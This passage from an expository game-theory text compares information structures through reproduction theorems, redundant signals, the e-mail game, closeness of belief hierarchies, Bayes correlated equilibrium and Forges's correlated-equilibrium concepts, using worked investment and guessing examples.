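$$\sum_{t_{-i}}p_i(\theta,t_{-i}\mid t_i)\prod_{j\neq i}b_j(t_j'\mid t_j)\;=\;p_i'(\theta,t_{-i}'\mid t_i')\quad\text{whenever } b_i(t_i'\mid t_i)>0.$$

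Gossner's equivalence carries over almost unchanged if each player in the scoring-rule game forecasts the state together with the others' reports. So $S$ induces every Bayes Nash outcome of $S'$ in every game with the given prior if and only if the players can faithfully reproduce $S'$ from $S$.

The belief condition has a strong consequence. Summing both sides over the others' new signals $t_{-i}'$ removes the rules $b_j$, whose probabilities add up to 1, and leaves

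$$p_i(\theta\mid t_i)\;=\;p_i'(\theta\mid t_i').$$

A player may turn one signal into another only if both give him the same belief about the state. After $t_i$, player $i$ has the same belief about the state and the others' new signals as $t_i'$ would give him in $S'$. Each of those new signals gives the same belief about the state as the signal it replaced, so player $i$ also has the same belief about the others' beliefs about the state. Repeating this step shows that $t_i$ and $t_i'$ agree at every level of the belief hierarchy. Together with the frequency condition, this means that $S$ and $S'$ produce the same hierarchies equally often in each state.

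Nash inclusion therefore cannot rank two structures that differ in what the players know about the state, which is why the public forecast and no forecast were unranked in the investment game. It also cannot rank two structures that differ only in what the players know about each other's beliefs, such as the public and private forecasts.

### One person who guesses the state

Suppose one person has to guess whether the state is 0 or 1, which are equally likely, and earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. The table gives the optimal outcomes, where $q$ is the probability that someone who knows nothing guesses 1.

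| State and guess | Full information | No information |
|---|---|---|
| State 0, guess 0 | 1/2 | (1 − q)/2 |
| State 0, guess 1 | 0 | q/2 |
| State 1, guess 0 | 0 | (1 − q)/2 |
| State 1, guess 1 | 1/2 | q/2 |

No value of $q$ makes the two columns equal. The uninformed person has many optimal outcomes and the informed person has only one, which is not among them, so neither set includes the other. Inclusion also fails in both directions for payoffs, because the informed person always expects 1 and the uninformed person always expects 1/2. Blackwell's theorem does rank the two, because it is about which expected payoff is higher.

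With a single player, the belief condition requires only that his belief about the state stay the same. Nash inclusion can then rank two experiments only if they lead to the same beliefs with the same frequencies. Such experiments have identical sets of optimal outcomes, so neither ranks strictly above the other. One structure can therefore be strictly richer than another only when there are at least two players.

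### Two coins that reveal nothing separately

Let the state again be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let each of two players privately see a fair coin. The coins agree in state 0 and differ in state 1:

| Player 1's coin, player 2's coin | State 0 | State 1 |
|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | 1/2 | 0 |
| heads, tails | 0 | 1/2 |
| tails, heads | 0 | 1/2 |
| tails, tails | 1/2 | 0 |

A player who sees heads learns nothing about the state, because he sees heads half the time in either state. He also learns nothing about the other coin, which is still equally likely to show heads or tails. Someone who saw both coins would know the state.

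Now each player chooses A or B. Both earn 1 if their actions agree in state 0 or differ in state 1, and otherwise both earn 0. Without signals, the players' actions cannot depend on the state. If they agree with probability $q$, they earn 1 with probability $q$ in state 0 and $1-q$ in state 1, so their expected payoff is 1/2 whatever they do. With the coins, each player can choose A on heads and B on tails. Their actions then agree exactly when the coins do, so both always earn 1. Neither wants to deviate, since 1 is the highest possible payoff.

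This structure is strictly richer than no signals. The players can reproduce the absence of signals by ignoring their coins. A player who has seen his coin still believes that each state has probability 1/2, as he would without it, so the belief condition holds. Therefore, in every game with this prior, every equilibrium outcome without signals is also an equilibrium outcome with the coins. The converse fails because players without signals cannot earn 1 in the game above.

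If payoffs did not depend on the state, the coins would be useless. Averaged over the two states, the four combinations of heads and tails each have probability 1/4, so the coins are independent, and players could get the same effect by each tossing their own coin. In games with known payoffs, Gossner's ranking therefore ranks the two coins equal to no signals. The coins are useful only because the *pair* depends on the state.

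The game also shows how little a richer structure has to do with a more accurate one. Let $x_i$ be the probability that player $i$ chooses A after heads minus the probability that he chooses A after tails. Each player then expects

$$\tfrac12\,(1+x_1x_2).$$

Player 1 does best with $x_1=1$ if $x_2$ is positive and with $x_1=-1$ if $x_2$ is negative. In equilibrium, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are therefore both 1, both −1, or both 0, and the players earn either 1 or 1/2.

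Now suppose the coins are less reliable and agree with probability 3/4 in state 0 and 1/4 in state 1. Choosing A on heads and B on tails is still an equilibrium, with a payoff of 3/4. Neither pair of coins is richer than the other, because the exact coins have no equilibrium with a payoff of 3/4 and the unreliable ones never allow a payoff of 1. Players with the exact coins could match the frequencies of the unreliable ones if one player sometimes acted as though his coin had landed the other way. But he would know how it had really landed and would earn more by acting on that.

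### Redundant signals

Heads and tails are redundant signals in this example. After seeing either one, a player believes each state has probability 1/2, is certain that the other player believes the same, is certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. Players who see nothing have the same beliefs, so we can't tell from these beliefs alone whether the coins exist, even though the coins double what the players can earn.

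Most redundant signals are more ordinary than the two coins, which together reveal the state. Suppose the forecaster in the investment game prints the public forecast in red or blue ink, chosen by a coin toss independent of demand. It is then an equilibrium for both firms to invest after a red "up" and stay out otherwise. This is worth 7/16 to each firm, half of what investing after every "up" is worth. Without the colours, the firms cannot produce this outcome, in which they sometimes both invest after "up" and sometimes both stay out, but never make different choices. The colour gives no information about demand, even to someone who knows everything the firms know.

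Merging all of a player's signals that carry the same hierarchy removes the redundancy from any structure. The merged structure is the poorest of all those that generate the same distribution of states and hierarchies, because any of them can reproduce it by replacing each player's signal with the corresponding hierarchy. The frequencies match by construction. The belief condition holds because a hierarchy already determines what a player believes about the state and the others' hierarchies, so his original signal adds nothing about either. For example, merging the signals in the two-coin structure gives the structure with no signals.

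Information structures thus fall into separate families, one for each distribution of states and belief hierarchies, and Nash inclusion never ranks structures from different families. Within a family, it compares structures by how they help players coordinate, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including the exact and the unreliable coins. Adding redundant signals makes a merged structure richer, but it can make a structure that already has redundant signals less rich. For example, when the mediator in Chicken reads his private recommendations aloud, all the signals are redundant before and after, yet the players lose the equilibrium that gave them 5 each.

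### Cherry and Smith, and outcome equivalence

Josh Cherry and Lones Smith's *Strategically Valuable Information* (2016), whose contribution first appeared in a working paper of October 2012, also extends Blackwell's comparison of experiments to games. The reproduction theorem implies that a ranking by inclusion of Bayes Nash outcomes across all games has to coincide with faithful reproduction, so it can't compare structures that differ in what players know about the state. A ranking that does compare them has to use a smaller class of games, another notion of equilibrium, or a criterion other than inclusion of outcomes.

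One example is the measure that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya introduced in 2010, which is the best equilibrium payoff in games where all players have the same interests. In such a game the best combination of strategies is always an equilibrium, because a deviation that helped one player would raise everybody's payoff. The belief condition is therefore unnecessary. Players who have the exact coins can add noise to imitate the unreliable ones, and they would choose not to only if they did better without it. By this measure, the exact coins rank above the unreliable ones and full information ranks above none. However, the ranking applies only to players who always agree about which outcome they want.

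A related question is when two structures have the *same* equilibrium outcomes in every game. In *Garbling of signals and outcome equivalence*, Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2013) took the view of a modeller, for whom such structures are interchangeable, and characterised this equivalence by garblings from one structure to the other, for three notions of equilibrium.

For Bayes Nash equilibrium, the reproduction theorem leads to a condition of this kind. Two structures have the same outcomes in all games if the players can faithfully reproduce each from the other. It turns out that only the frequency condition needs checking, provided that it holds in both directions. The reason involves *mutual information*, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much one random quantity tells about another. Adding independent noise to either quantity can never increase it. If the players garble their signals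 $t$ in a finite structure $S$ into the signals $t'$ of $S'$, then

$$I\big(t_i;(\theta,t_{-i})\big)\;\ge\;I\big(t_i;(\theta,t_{-i}')\big)\;\ge\;I\big(t_i';(\theta,t_{-i}')\big).$$

In the first step the other players add noise, and in the second player $i$ does. The left-hand term depends only on $S$ and the right-hand term only on $S'$. If the players can also garble $S'$ back into $S$, the right-hand term is at least as large as the left-hand one, so all three terms are equal. Equality in the second step means that a player who knows $t_i'$ learns nothing more from $t_i$ about the state and the others' new signals, which is the belief condition. The exact coins fail the test against the unreliable ones because the players can add noise but cannot remove it afterwards.

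The other two notions Lehrer and colleagues studied add a mediator. In an *agent normal-form correlated equilibrium*, the mediator doesn't know the players' signals. He draws an action for every signal each player might receive, and each player hears only the action for the signal he received. In the *belief invariant Bayesian solution*, the mediator knows the signals and may use them, but a player must not learn anything new about the others' signals from the mediator's recommendation.

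Whether two structures are equivalent depends on the mediator. A public coin toss unrelated to the state is more useful than no signals under Bayes Nash equilibrium, since it lets players coordinate. Under the other two notions, the coin toss is equivalent to no signals because the mediator can toss a coin himself. The two coins that jointly reveal the state are more useful than no signals under all three notions. If the players have no signals, a mediator who knows only their signals knows nothing about the state, so he cannot help them earn more than 1/2 in the game with actions A and B.

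### From ranking to closeness

Gensbittel and colleagues remark that comparing equilibrium payoffs across information structures is trivial when any game can be chosen. Their all-or-nothing result on payoff gaps and the reproduction theorem both separate information structures by their belief hierarchies, and neither distinguishes small differences in information from large ones.

Part of the difficulty is that a small change in information can abruptly change the set of exact equilibria. In the investment game, consider a public forecast that is right with probability $r$. After "down", joint investment earns each firm $3(1-r)-2r=3-5r$ on average. At $r=0.59$ each firm gains 0.05, so there is an equilibrium in which the firms always invest. At $r=0.61$ each loses 0.05, so that equilibrium disappears. The outcome survives if we also allow behaviour that lowers a player's payoff by at most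 some small amount, such as 0.05. Gensbittel and colleagues' own game also relies on exactness, because the second player bets a small stake on the information structure, and a player who didn't mind losing it could bet either way.

Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024), in *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, replaced exact comparison with a measure of closeness. They asked how similar two information structures must be for their equilibrium outcomes to be similar. To keep redundant signals from interfering, they excluded them from the structures, so that each of a player's signals is a different belief hierarchy, and allowed for coordination in the notion of equilibrium instead. A mediator who knows the state and all the hierarchies may recommend actions, provided the recommendations satisfy *obedience* within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and *belief invariance*. Obedience within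 $\varepsilon$ means that a player who follows his recommendation loses less than $\varepsilon$ compared with any other action. Belief invariance means that the probability that player $i$ hears a particular recommendation may depend on his own hierarchy, but not on the state or the others' hierarchies.

The two-coin example fits this description, with a mediator in place of the coins. The mediator looks at the state and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to recommend A or B to player 1. He recommends the same action to player 2 in state 0 and the opposite one in state 1. Each player hears A half the time in either state, so neither learns anything about the state from his own recommendation, and both earn 1. In general, these equilibria are the Bayes Nash equilibria possible when the players may also observe a correlating device that leaves their hierarchies unchanged. Unlike the mediator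 in the belief invariant Bayesian solution, this one can use the state itself, so the two coins and no signals count as the same information.

Two structures can fail to be close even if the players' beliefs about the state, and their beliefs about each other's beliefs, are close up to some high level. The classic example is Ariel Rubinstein's e-mail game of 1989, which Bergemann and colleagues cite. The investment game can serve as a version of it if a firm that invests alone loses 4 instead of 1. When demand is common knowledge, both firms can invest under High demand and stay out under Low, and each has an expected payoff of 1.5.

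Suppose only firm 1 learns demand. If demand is High, its computer sends firm 2 a message, which gets lost one time in a hundred, and firm 2 doesn't reply. Firm 1 can still invest whenever demand is High, because it is 99 per cent sure that firm 2 has received the message and will invest too. It expects 2.93 from investing under High demand, or about 1.47 before it learns demand. Firm 2 invests when it receives the message, and expects about 1.49 before it knows whether one will arrive. The outcome is close to the one under common knowledge.

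Now let the computers confirm each message automatically, then confirm the confirmation, and so on until one gets lost. Each message again has a 1 per cent chance of getting lost, and each firm sees only how many it has received. Under Low demand, firm 1 stays out. If firm 2 has received nothing, demand is almost certainly Low, so firm 2 stays out too. If demand is High but firm 1 has received no confirmation, either its message or the reply got lost. The message had to survive before the reply could go missing, so the first possibility is slightly more likely, with probability $1/(2-0.01)$, or about 0.503. In that case firm 2 stays out. Firm 1 therefore expects at most

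$$0.497\cdot 3-0.503\cdot 4\;\approx\;-0.52$$

from investing, and it stays out. A firm 2 that has received exactly one message makes the same calculation about firm 1, and the argument repeats for every number of messages. Neither firm ever invests, although under High demand an average of 99 messages get through. Smaller error rates do not help, because the missing message is always more likely to be the earlier one. Nor does a small tolerance for losses, because investing would cost a firm about half a unit.

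The firms lack *approximate common knowledge*. An event is common $p$-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least $p$, everyone believes with probability at least $p$ that everyone does, and so on. It is approximate common knowledge if this holds for some $p$ close to 1. When a single unconfirmed message has arrived, High demand is common 0.99-belief. With automatic confirmations, High demand is never common $p$-belief for any $p$ of one half or more, because after any number of messages a firm thinks it more likely than not that its partner has stopped one step earlier.

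Bergemann and colleagues accordingly base the distance between two structures on the situations in which the state is the same and the players' hierarchies are within $\varepsilon$ of hierarchies that can occur under both structures. The distance is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which, under each structure, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the players have common $(1-\varepsilon)$-belief that they are in such a situation. Forecasters who are right 75 and 76 per cent of the time are close in this sense, and the distance goes to 0 as their accuracies approach each other. As the error rate goes to 0, the structure with a single message also approaches common knowledge of demand, but the structure with automatic confirmations does not.

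Their main theorem shows that this is the coarsest notion of closeness under which equilibrium outcomes vary continuously with information. Close structures have similar outcomes, once one allows small losses. Any coarser notion would count as close some structures whose outcomes stay apart in some game. The theorem fixes the players, the states and the prior, and covers games with finitely many actions and bounded payoffs.

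The same notion of closeness arises from a theory of behaviour that doesn't assume equilibrium. In 2006, Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris proposed comparing single hierarchies by the actions that are *rationalisable* at each, roughly those a player can justify by some belief about rational opponents. Two structures are close in the newer sense if and only if, with high probability, the players' hierarchies are close in Dekel, Fudenberg and Morris's sense. This makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of the mediator.

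Bergemann and colleagues show that the theory adds little to ordinary closeness of probabilities in many simple settings: with one player, with perfectly correlated signals such as a public forecast, with independent signals, and with any fixed finite set of hierarchies. The full definition matters for cases like the e-mail game, where the number of possible signals is unlimited and each signal gives a player partial information about what the other player has received.

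Bergemann and colleagues call a structure *simple* if each player has finitely many signals and each signal gives him a different belief about the state. The private forecasts are simple, since "up" gives a belief of 3/4 and "down" gives a belief of 1/4. The automatic confirmations are not, because firm 2 is certain of High demand whether it has received one message or fifty. The theorem that simple structures are dense means that every structure, however complicated, has simple ones arbitrarily close to it. In a simple structure, a player's belief about the state identifies his whole hierarchy.

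Closeness addresses the complaint that all differences in information look equally large, but it does not rank information structures. It is symmetric, and a small distance means that each structure can approximately produce the other's outcomes. The 75 per cent forecaster is therefore close to the 76 per cent forecaster, and closeness ranks neither above the other. Bergemann and Morris rank the 76 per cent forecaster higher, by individual sufficiency, because their notion of equilibrium lets players have more information than the structure provides.

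## Bayes correlated equilibrium and the effect of more information on it

An economist who studies the investment game may know that both firms read the public forecast, but she can seldom be sure that they know nothing else. One firm may have a friend at the statistics office, or both may talk to the same customers. Bergemann and Morris (2013), in *Robust Predictions in Games with Incomplete Information*, pointed out that such information is in people's minds and very hard to observe, yet equilibrium outcomes are very sensitive to it. They therefore looked for the outcomes that could occur under any information the players might have. Their general definition treats an information structure as the minimum that the players know.

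### Obedience

The definition again uses a mediator, but this one knows the state $\theta$ and all the players' signals $t$. He follows a *decision rule* $\sigma$, where $\sigma(a\mid t,\theta)$ is the probability that he recommends the action profile $a$, and he tells each player only that player's own action. The rule is a *Bayes correlated equilibrium* if it satisfies *obedience*. That is, for every player $i$, signal $t_i$, recommendation $a_i$ and alternative $a_i'$,

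$$\sum_{\theta,\,t_{-i},\,a_{-i}}\psi(\theta)\,\pi(t_i,t_{-i}\mid\theta)\,\sigma(a_i,a_{-i}\mid t_i,t_{-i},\theta)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big]\;\ge\;0 .$$

The product $\psi\,\pi\,\sigma$ is the probability that the state is $\theta$, the players observe $t$ and the mediator recommends $a$. Player $i$ knows $t_i$ and $a_i$, so the sum runs only over the state, the others' signals and the others' recommendations. The bracket is what he gains by obeying instead of choosing $a_i'$. Dividing the sum by the total probability of $t_i$ and $a_i$ would turn the weights into his beliefs, by Bayes's rule, without changing the sign. Because he knows the decision rule, he can learn about the state from his recommendation, and he uses that knowledge even when he considers disobeying.

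With a single state and no signals, the inequality becomes the condition for a correlated equilibrium. If the mediator only carries out the players' own strategies, so that $\sigma(a\mid t,\theta)=\prod_i\beta_i(a_i\mid t_i)$, it becomes the condition for a Bayes Nash equilibrium. Every Bayes Nash equilibrium is therefore a Bayes correlated equilibrium. Because the inequalities are linear in $\sigma$, linear programming can find the whole set, and any mixture of two Bayes correlated equilibria is another one. Tamer, Ziani and Syrgkanis (2018), in *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information*, use this convexity to pool data from auctions in which the bidders had different information.

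In the investment game without signals, suppose the mediator always gives both firms the same advice. He tells them to invest with probability $h$ under High demand and $l$ under Low. A firm told to stay out knows that its partner will stay out too, so it obeys. A firm told to invest obeys if $3h\ge 2l$. The firms may therefore always invest ($h=l=1$), or invest exactly when demand is High ($h=1$, $l=0$), which is worth 3/2 to each. They may also behave as if they had the public forecast and invested only after "up" ($h=3/4$, $l=1/4$).

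If the firms can read the forecast, the mediator can give different advice after "up" and after "down", but the advice must satisfy obedience in both cases. With subscripts for the two forecasts, the conditions are $9h_u\ge 2l_u$ and $h_d\ge 2l_d$. After "down", the firms can invest together under Low demand at most half the time. Overall, the chance of joint investment under Low demand is at most ¼·1 + ¾·½ = 5/8, so "both always invest" is no longer possible. No new pair $(h,l)$ appears, because a weighted sum of the two conditions gives back $3h\ge 2l$. Under Bayes Nash equilibrium, by contrast, the same forecast removed one outcome and created another.

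### Extra signals in place of the mediator

An *expansion* of an information structure gives each player a further signal $m_i$ in addition to his original signal $t_i$. The players know the rule $\varphi(m\mid t,\theta)$, which gives the probability of the further signals and may depend on the state and everyone's original signals. The further signals may be useless.

Bergemann and Morris proved that a decision rule is a Bayes correlated equilibrium under a structure if and only if it describes Bayes Nash play under some expansion of that structure. Averaging over the signals gives the same equivalence for outcomes. Oyama proves both directions for players who start with no signals in *Bayes Correlated Equilibrium* (2023). The general proof is the same with $t_i$ held fixed.

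Start with an expansion and an equilibrium in which player $i$ takes action $a_i$ with probability $\beta_i(a_i\mid t_i,m_i)$. The resulting decision rule is

$$\sigma(a\mid t,\theta)=\sum_m\varphi(m\mid t,\theta)\prod_i\beta_i(a_i\mid t_i,m_i).$$

If player $i$ sometimes takes $a_i$ after $t_i$ and $m_i$, then no alternative $a_i'$ does better there:

$$\sum_{\theta,\,t_{-i},\,m_{-i},\,a_{-i}}\psi(\theta)\,\pi(t\mid\theta)\,\varphi(m\mid t,\theta)\prod_{j\ne i}\beta_j(a_j\mid t_j,m_j)\,\big[u_i(a_i,a_{-i},\theta)-u_i(a_i',a_{-i},\theta)\big]\ge 0.$$

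Multiplying by $\beta_i(a_i\mid t_i,m_i)$ and summing over $m_i$ gives the obedience inequality. For example, suppose a firm invests after a tip from a friend and also after a good report from its sales staff. If investing is right in each case, it is also right when the firm knows only that one of the two has happened. So if a mediator replaces the tip and the report with the recommendation "invest", the firm has no reason to disobey.

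The other half starts with a decision rule $\sigma$ that satisfies obedience. Let each player's further signal be the action the mediator would have recommended, so that $\varphi=\sigma$, and let every player take the action his further signal indicates. The condition for these strategies to be a Bayes Nash equilibrium is then the obedience inequality, which $\sigma$ satisfies.

Gossner's theorem needs a belief condition because players who garble their signals still remember the originals. The theorem for Bayes correlated equilibrium does not need this condition. It allows any expansion, so one can choose an expansion in which a player never received the finer information.

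Additional signals can therefore only remove outcomes. Suppose a second structure is an expansion of the first. Any expansion of the second is then also an expansion of the first, so every outcome possible under some expansion of the second is possible under some expansion of the first. This holds in every game.

The set of Bayes correlated equilibria is large because it includes every equilibrium of every expansion of the information structure. When the mediator reveals demand to both firms, one equilibrium is for both to invest only when demand is High, and another is for both to ignore him and never invest. The theorem shows that an outcome is consistent with equilibrium, but not whether players with those signals would reach it.

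### One player with a signal of accuracy q

The effect of better information is easiest to see with the person who earns 1 for correctly guessing which of two equally likely states, 0 or 1, has occurred. Suppose he now has a signal, also 0 or 1, that matches the state with probability $q\ge 1/2$ in either state. Let $x$ and $y$ be his chances of guessing correctly in states 0 and 1, respectively. Each outcome is then a point $(x,y)$ in the unit square.

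Write $c_{\theta t}$ for the probability that the mediator recommends the correct guess when the state is $\theta$ and the signal is $t$. Then

$$x=q\,c_{00}+(1-q)\,c_{01},\qquad y=q\,c_{11}+(1-q)\,c_{10}.$$

Suppose the player has seen 1 and the mediator recommends 0. The player obeys if state 0 is at least as likely as state 1, which means that $(1-q)\,c_{01}\ge q\,(1-c_{11})$, or

$$q\,c_{11}+(1-q)\,c_{01}\;\ge\;q .$$

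The left-hand side is his chance of being right after signal 1. It must be at least $q$, because he could always ignore the mediator and follow his signal. When the mediator recommends 1, obedience requires only that the same expression be at least $1-q$, which is a weaker condition. By the same reasoning, $q\,c_{00}+(1-q)\,c_{10}\ge q$ after signal 0. Adding the two conditions gives

$$x+y\;\ge\;2q .$$

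Every point of the square that satisfies this inequality is also attainable. These points form a triangle with corners $(1,1)$, $(1,2q-1)$ and $(2q-1,1)$. The mediator attains $(1,1)$ by revealing the state. To attain $(1,2q-1)$, the mediator always recommends 0 unless both the state and the signal are 1, in which case he recommends 1 with probability $(2q-1)/q$. When $q=3/4$, that probability is 2/3. A player who sees signal 1 but is told to guess 0 then finds the two states equally likely (¼·1 against ¾·⅓), so he is just willing to guess 0. The rule for the third corner is the same with 0 and 1 swapped, and mixtures of the three rules attain the rest of the triangle. The triangle's two equal sides have length $2-2q$, so its area is $2(1-q)^2$.

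Now suppose there is no mediator and the player may respond to his signal in any way, sensible or not. Following the signal gives $(q,q)$, always guessing the opposite gives $(1-q,1-q)$, always guessing 0 gives $(1,0)$, and always guessing 1 gives $(0,1)$. By randomising, he can reach any point in the rhombus with these four corners, which has area $2q-1$.

| Accuracy of the signal | What he could do with the signal alone | Bayes correlated equilibria | Bayes Nash equilibria |
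|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1/2 | the line x + y = 1, area 0 | area 1/2 | the line x + y = 1 |
| q = 3/4 | area 1/2 | area 1/8 | the point (3/4, 3/4) |
| q = 1 | the whole square, area 1 | the point (1, 1) | the point (1, 1) |

Better information enlarges the set of outcomes that the player can produce with the signal alone, but shrinks the set of outcomes that are obedient. The Bayes Nash outcomes are the intersection of these two sets, so the sets of Bayes Nash outcomes under different signals need not be nested, and the last column shows that they are not. Only the shrinking of the obedient set affects Bayes correlated equilibrium. The mediator can supply any information that the player lacks, so a poor signal never limits what the player can do, and a better signal only gives him more reasons to refuse the mediator's recommendation.

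Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, connect both effects to Blackwell's theorem. One experiment makes more outcomes possible than a second in every decision problem if and only if the second is a garbling of the first. The same condition is necessary and sufficient for the first to have a smaller set of Bayes correlated equilibria in every decision problem. Individual sufficiency extends this ranking to several players.

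In a given problem, a small improvement in information may not rule out any equilibrium outcomes. Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Information Design, Bayesian Persuasion, and Bayes Correlated Equilibrium*, consider a depositor whose bank is equally likely to be solvent or insolvent. If he leaves his money in the bank, he gains less than 1 when it is solvent and loses 1 when it is insolvent. If he withdraws, he gets 0. Suppose the gain is 0.9 and the mediator never tells him to withdraw from a solvent bank. An uninformed depositor must then withdraw from an insolvent bank at least 10 per cent of the time. If he has a signal that is right 52 per cent of the time, the minimum is still 10 per cent, because this signal alone would never persuade him to stay. With a signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, the minimum rises to 43 per cent.

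### What other mediators know and reveal

Theorists had extended correlated equilibrium to games with uncertain payoffs in several ways before Bergemann and Morris. Françoise Forges compared these extensions in *Five Legitimate Definitions of Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information* (1993). A mistake in that article led her to re-examine some of them in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited* (2006). In all five definitions, the mediator has no information about the state beyond what the players collectively know. The table follows Bergemann and Morris' description of the five and adds the two versions whose mediator can also use the state.

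| Concept | What the mediator can use | What a player hears |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes correlated equilibrium | The state and all signals | His action |
| Belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium | The state and all signals | His action, which tells him nothing new about the state or the others' signals |
| Bayesian solution | All signals | His action |
| Belief invariant Bayesian solution | All signals | His action, which tells him nothing new about the others' signals |
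| Agent normal form correlated equilibrium | No signals; he draws an action for every signal a player might receive | The action for the signal he did receive |
| Communication equilibrium | Whatever signals the players report | His action |
| Strategic form correlated equilibrium | No signals | A whole plan, with an action for every signal he might have received |

Every Bayesian solution is a Bayes correlated equilibrium, and Forges's other four concepts are special cases of the Bayesian solution. A strategic form correlated equilibrium is always both an agent normal form correlated equilibrium and a communication equilibrium. An agent normal form correlated equilibrium is always a belief invariant Bayesian solution. Forges gave examples showing that no other inclusions among the five hold in general. In *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete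 Information Games*, Milchtaich (2014) divided the possibilities more finely and counted 14 or 15 classes of correlated equilibrium outcomes alone.

In the investment game without signals, Forges's mediators have no information about the state to pass on, so neither firm can expect a payoff above 1/2. A mediator who can base recommendations on the state can raise each firm's expected payoff to 3/2.

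One of Milchtaich's examples shows the difference between a mediator who knows the players' signals and one who must prepare an action for each signal in advance. Two players each privately see plus or minus, and all four combinations are equally likely. They are to choose the same action, A or B, if both see plus, and different actions otherwise. A mediator who knows both signals can pick one of the two suitable pairs of actions at random. Each player is then told A half the time and B half the time, whatever the other has seen, so he learns nothing about the other's signal. A mediator who prepares the actions in advance cannot always produce a suitable pair. If both players are to choose A after plus, each must choose B after minus, but then they also choose the same action when both see minus. If each player's payoff were 1 for a correct combination and 0 for an incorrect one, each would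 get 1 with the first mediator and at most 3/4 on average with the second.

A mediator who has to ask the players for their signals is restricted in a different way, even if he knows the state. At the corner $(1,1/2)$ of the guessing problem with $q=3/4$, a player who has seen 0 always hears "0" and is right three times in four. If he claimed to have seen 1, the mediator would advise him correctly whenever the state was 0 and two times in three when it was 1. He would then be right with probability $3/4+(1/4)(2/3)=11/12$, so he would lie. To prevent this, the mediator must treat both reports alike in state 1, which raises the lowest possible $y$ when $x=1$ from $1/2$ to $2/3$. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) therefore uses Bayes correlated equilibrium as the benchmark for mediators who need not elicit the players' information, for instance because they can verify it directly.

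A player who hears a whole plan may learn so much from it that he no longer wants to follow it. In another of Milchtaich's examples, a player initially assigns probability 0.5 to the other player having a certain signal. The instruction "L" raises this probability to 0.6, and he is willing to follow it. If he heard separately drawn instructions for both of his own possible signals, and both were "L", the probability would rise to almost 0.7, and above 2/3 he might prefer the other action. This difference between hearing one action and hearing a plan arises only when the mediator correlates what players do. *The power of mediators* (2025) points out that the Nash equilibria are the same whether one treats each player's plan as a single choice or each of his possible signals as a separate player.

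### Correlation without new beliefs

Bergemann and colleagues required their mediator to satisfy belief invariance when they defined closeness. Liu (2015) proved in *Correlation and common priors in games with incomplete information* that any information structure splits into a structure without redundant signals and a correlating device from which no single player learns anything. Further signals can therefore affect behaviour by changing the players' belief hierarchies or by correlating their actions. Bayes correlated equilibrium allows for both effects, while its belief-invariant version allows only for correlation.

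*Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2026) gives a reason to take the belief-invariant version seriously even when the modeller thinks she knows the players' beliefs. It uses the game from the two-coin example, in which the players should match in state 0 and differ in state 1. Without signals, every pair of strategies is a Bayes Nash equilibrium.

Morris and Ui then changed the information slightly. A count starts at 0 and repeatedly rises by one, with a small probability $\varepsilon$ of stopping before each increase. If it stops at 0, player 1 does best to choose A whatever player 2 does, and player 2 does best to do the opposite of player 1. The state is 0 if the count stops at an odd number, and 1 if it stops at an even number from 2 upwards. Player 1 cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on, while player 2 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, and so on. Each player finds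 the lower of the two numbers he cannot tell apart slightly more likely.

At 0, player 1 chooses A. Player 2 at 0 or 1 thinks 0 a little more likely and chooses B. Player 1 at 1 or 2 thinks 1 more likely and wants to match, so also chooses B. Player 2 at 2 or 3 wants to differ, so chooses A. Continuing in this way fixes every action, so the changed game has only one equilibrium. As $\varepsilon$ goes to 0, each player's belief approaches even odds on the two original states, but the players almost always match in state 0 and differ in state 1, and each earns close to 1. No Bayes Nash equilibrium of the original game resembles this behaviour, but it is a belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium of that game, with recommendations that reproduce the two coins.

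### Whether the mediator is contrived

The mediator in a Bayes correlated equilibrium may know a state that none of the players knows. Bergemann and Morris conceded that this "seems contrived" to someone defining a notion of equilibrium from scratch, but replied that the assumption delivers exactly the outcomes that can occur across all possible information structures. In *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, Makris and Renou (2021) extend the concept to games in which players move more than once, and they likewise call the omniscient mediator a metaphor.

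The proof supports this reply because it shows that ordinary signals can replace the mediator. Signals can also depend on the state even if no one knows what the state is. In Bergemann and Morris's example, a doctor does not know what is wrong with a patient but can choose a test whose result depends on it.

The reply is weaker if some of these signals could not exist. The firms can invest exactly when demand is High only if both foresee demand perfectly. If the best conceivable forecast is right only three times in four, the set of Bayes correlated equilibria is too large. The modeller can correct this by treating that forecast as the state. Joint investment is then worth 7/4 to each firm in the state "up" and −3/4 in the state "down", and the best outcome is worth 7/8 to each instead of 3/2. The set's credibility therefore depends on the modeller's choice of what the players could conceivably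 find out. The set also excludes cases where firms disagree about how reliable a tip is, since all players must share a prior and know how the further signals arise.

The objection is strongest when the mediator is a real person or institution. A bank regulator who advises depositors has to find out what they already know, and they may have reasons to mislead her. If she cannot verify their reports, Bayes correlated equilibrium may overstate what she can achieve.

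It also has some force if the aim is to work out what rationality implies for players whose information the model describes completely. Forges (2023), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*, recalls Aumann's result that, when payoffs are known, players who share a prior and maximise expected utility given their beliefs choose actions that follow a correlated equilibrium distribution. In the 1993 article, Forges proved the corresponding result for uncertain payoffs, using the agent normal form correlated equilibrium. Bergemann and Morris instead consider the belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibrium the right concept for studying common knowledge of rationality under a common prior. Unlike the agent normal form version, it lets the correlation between players' actions depend on the state.

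Neither concept could support a ranking in which more information always means a smaller set. With one player, both allow only what he would choose with his own signal, as does every other concept in the table except Bayes correlated equilibrium. In the guessing problem, those outcomes were not nested. The sets become nested only if the mediator can tell the player something about the state that his own signal does not reveal.

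## Individual sufficiency, the ranking of Bergemann and Morris

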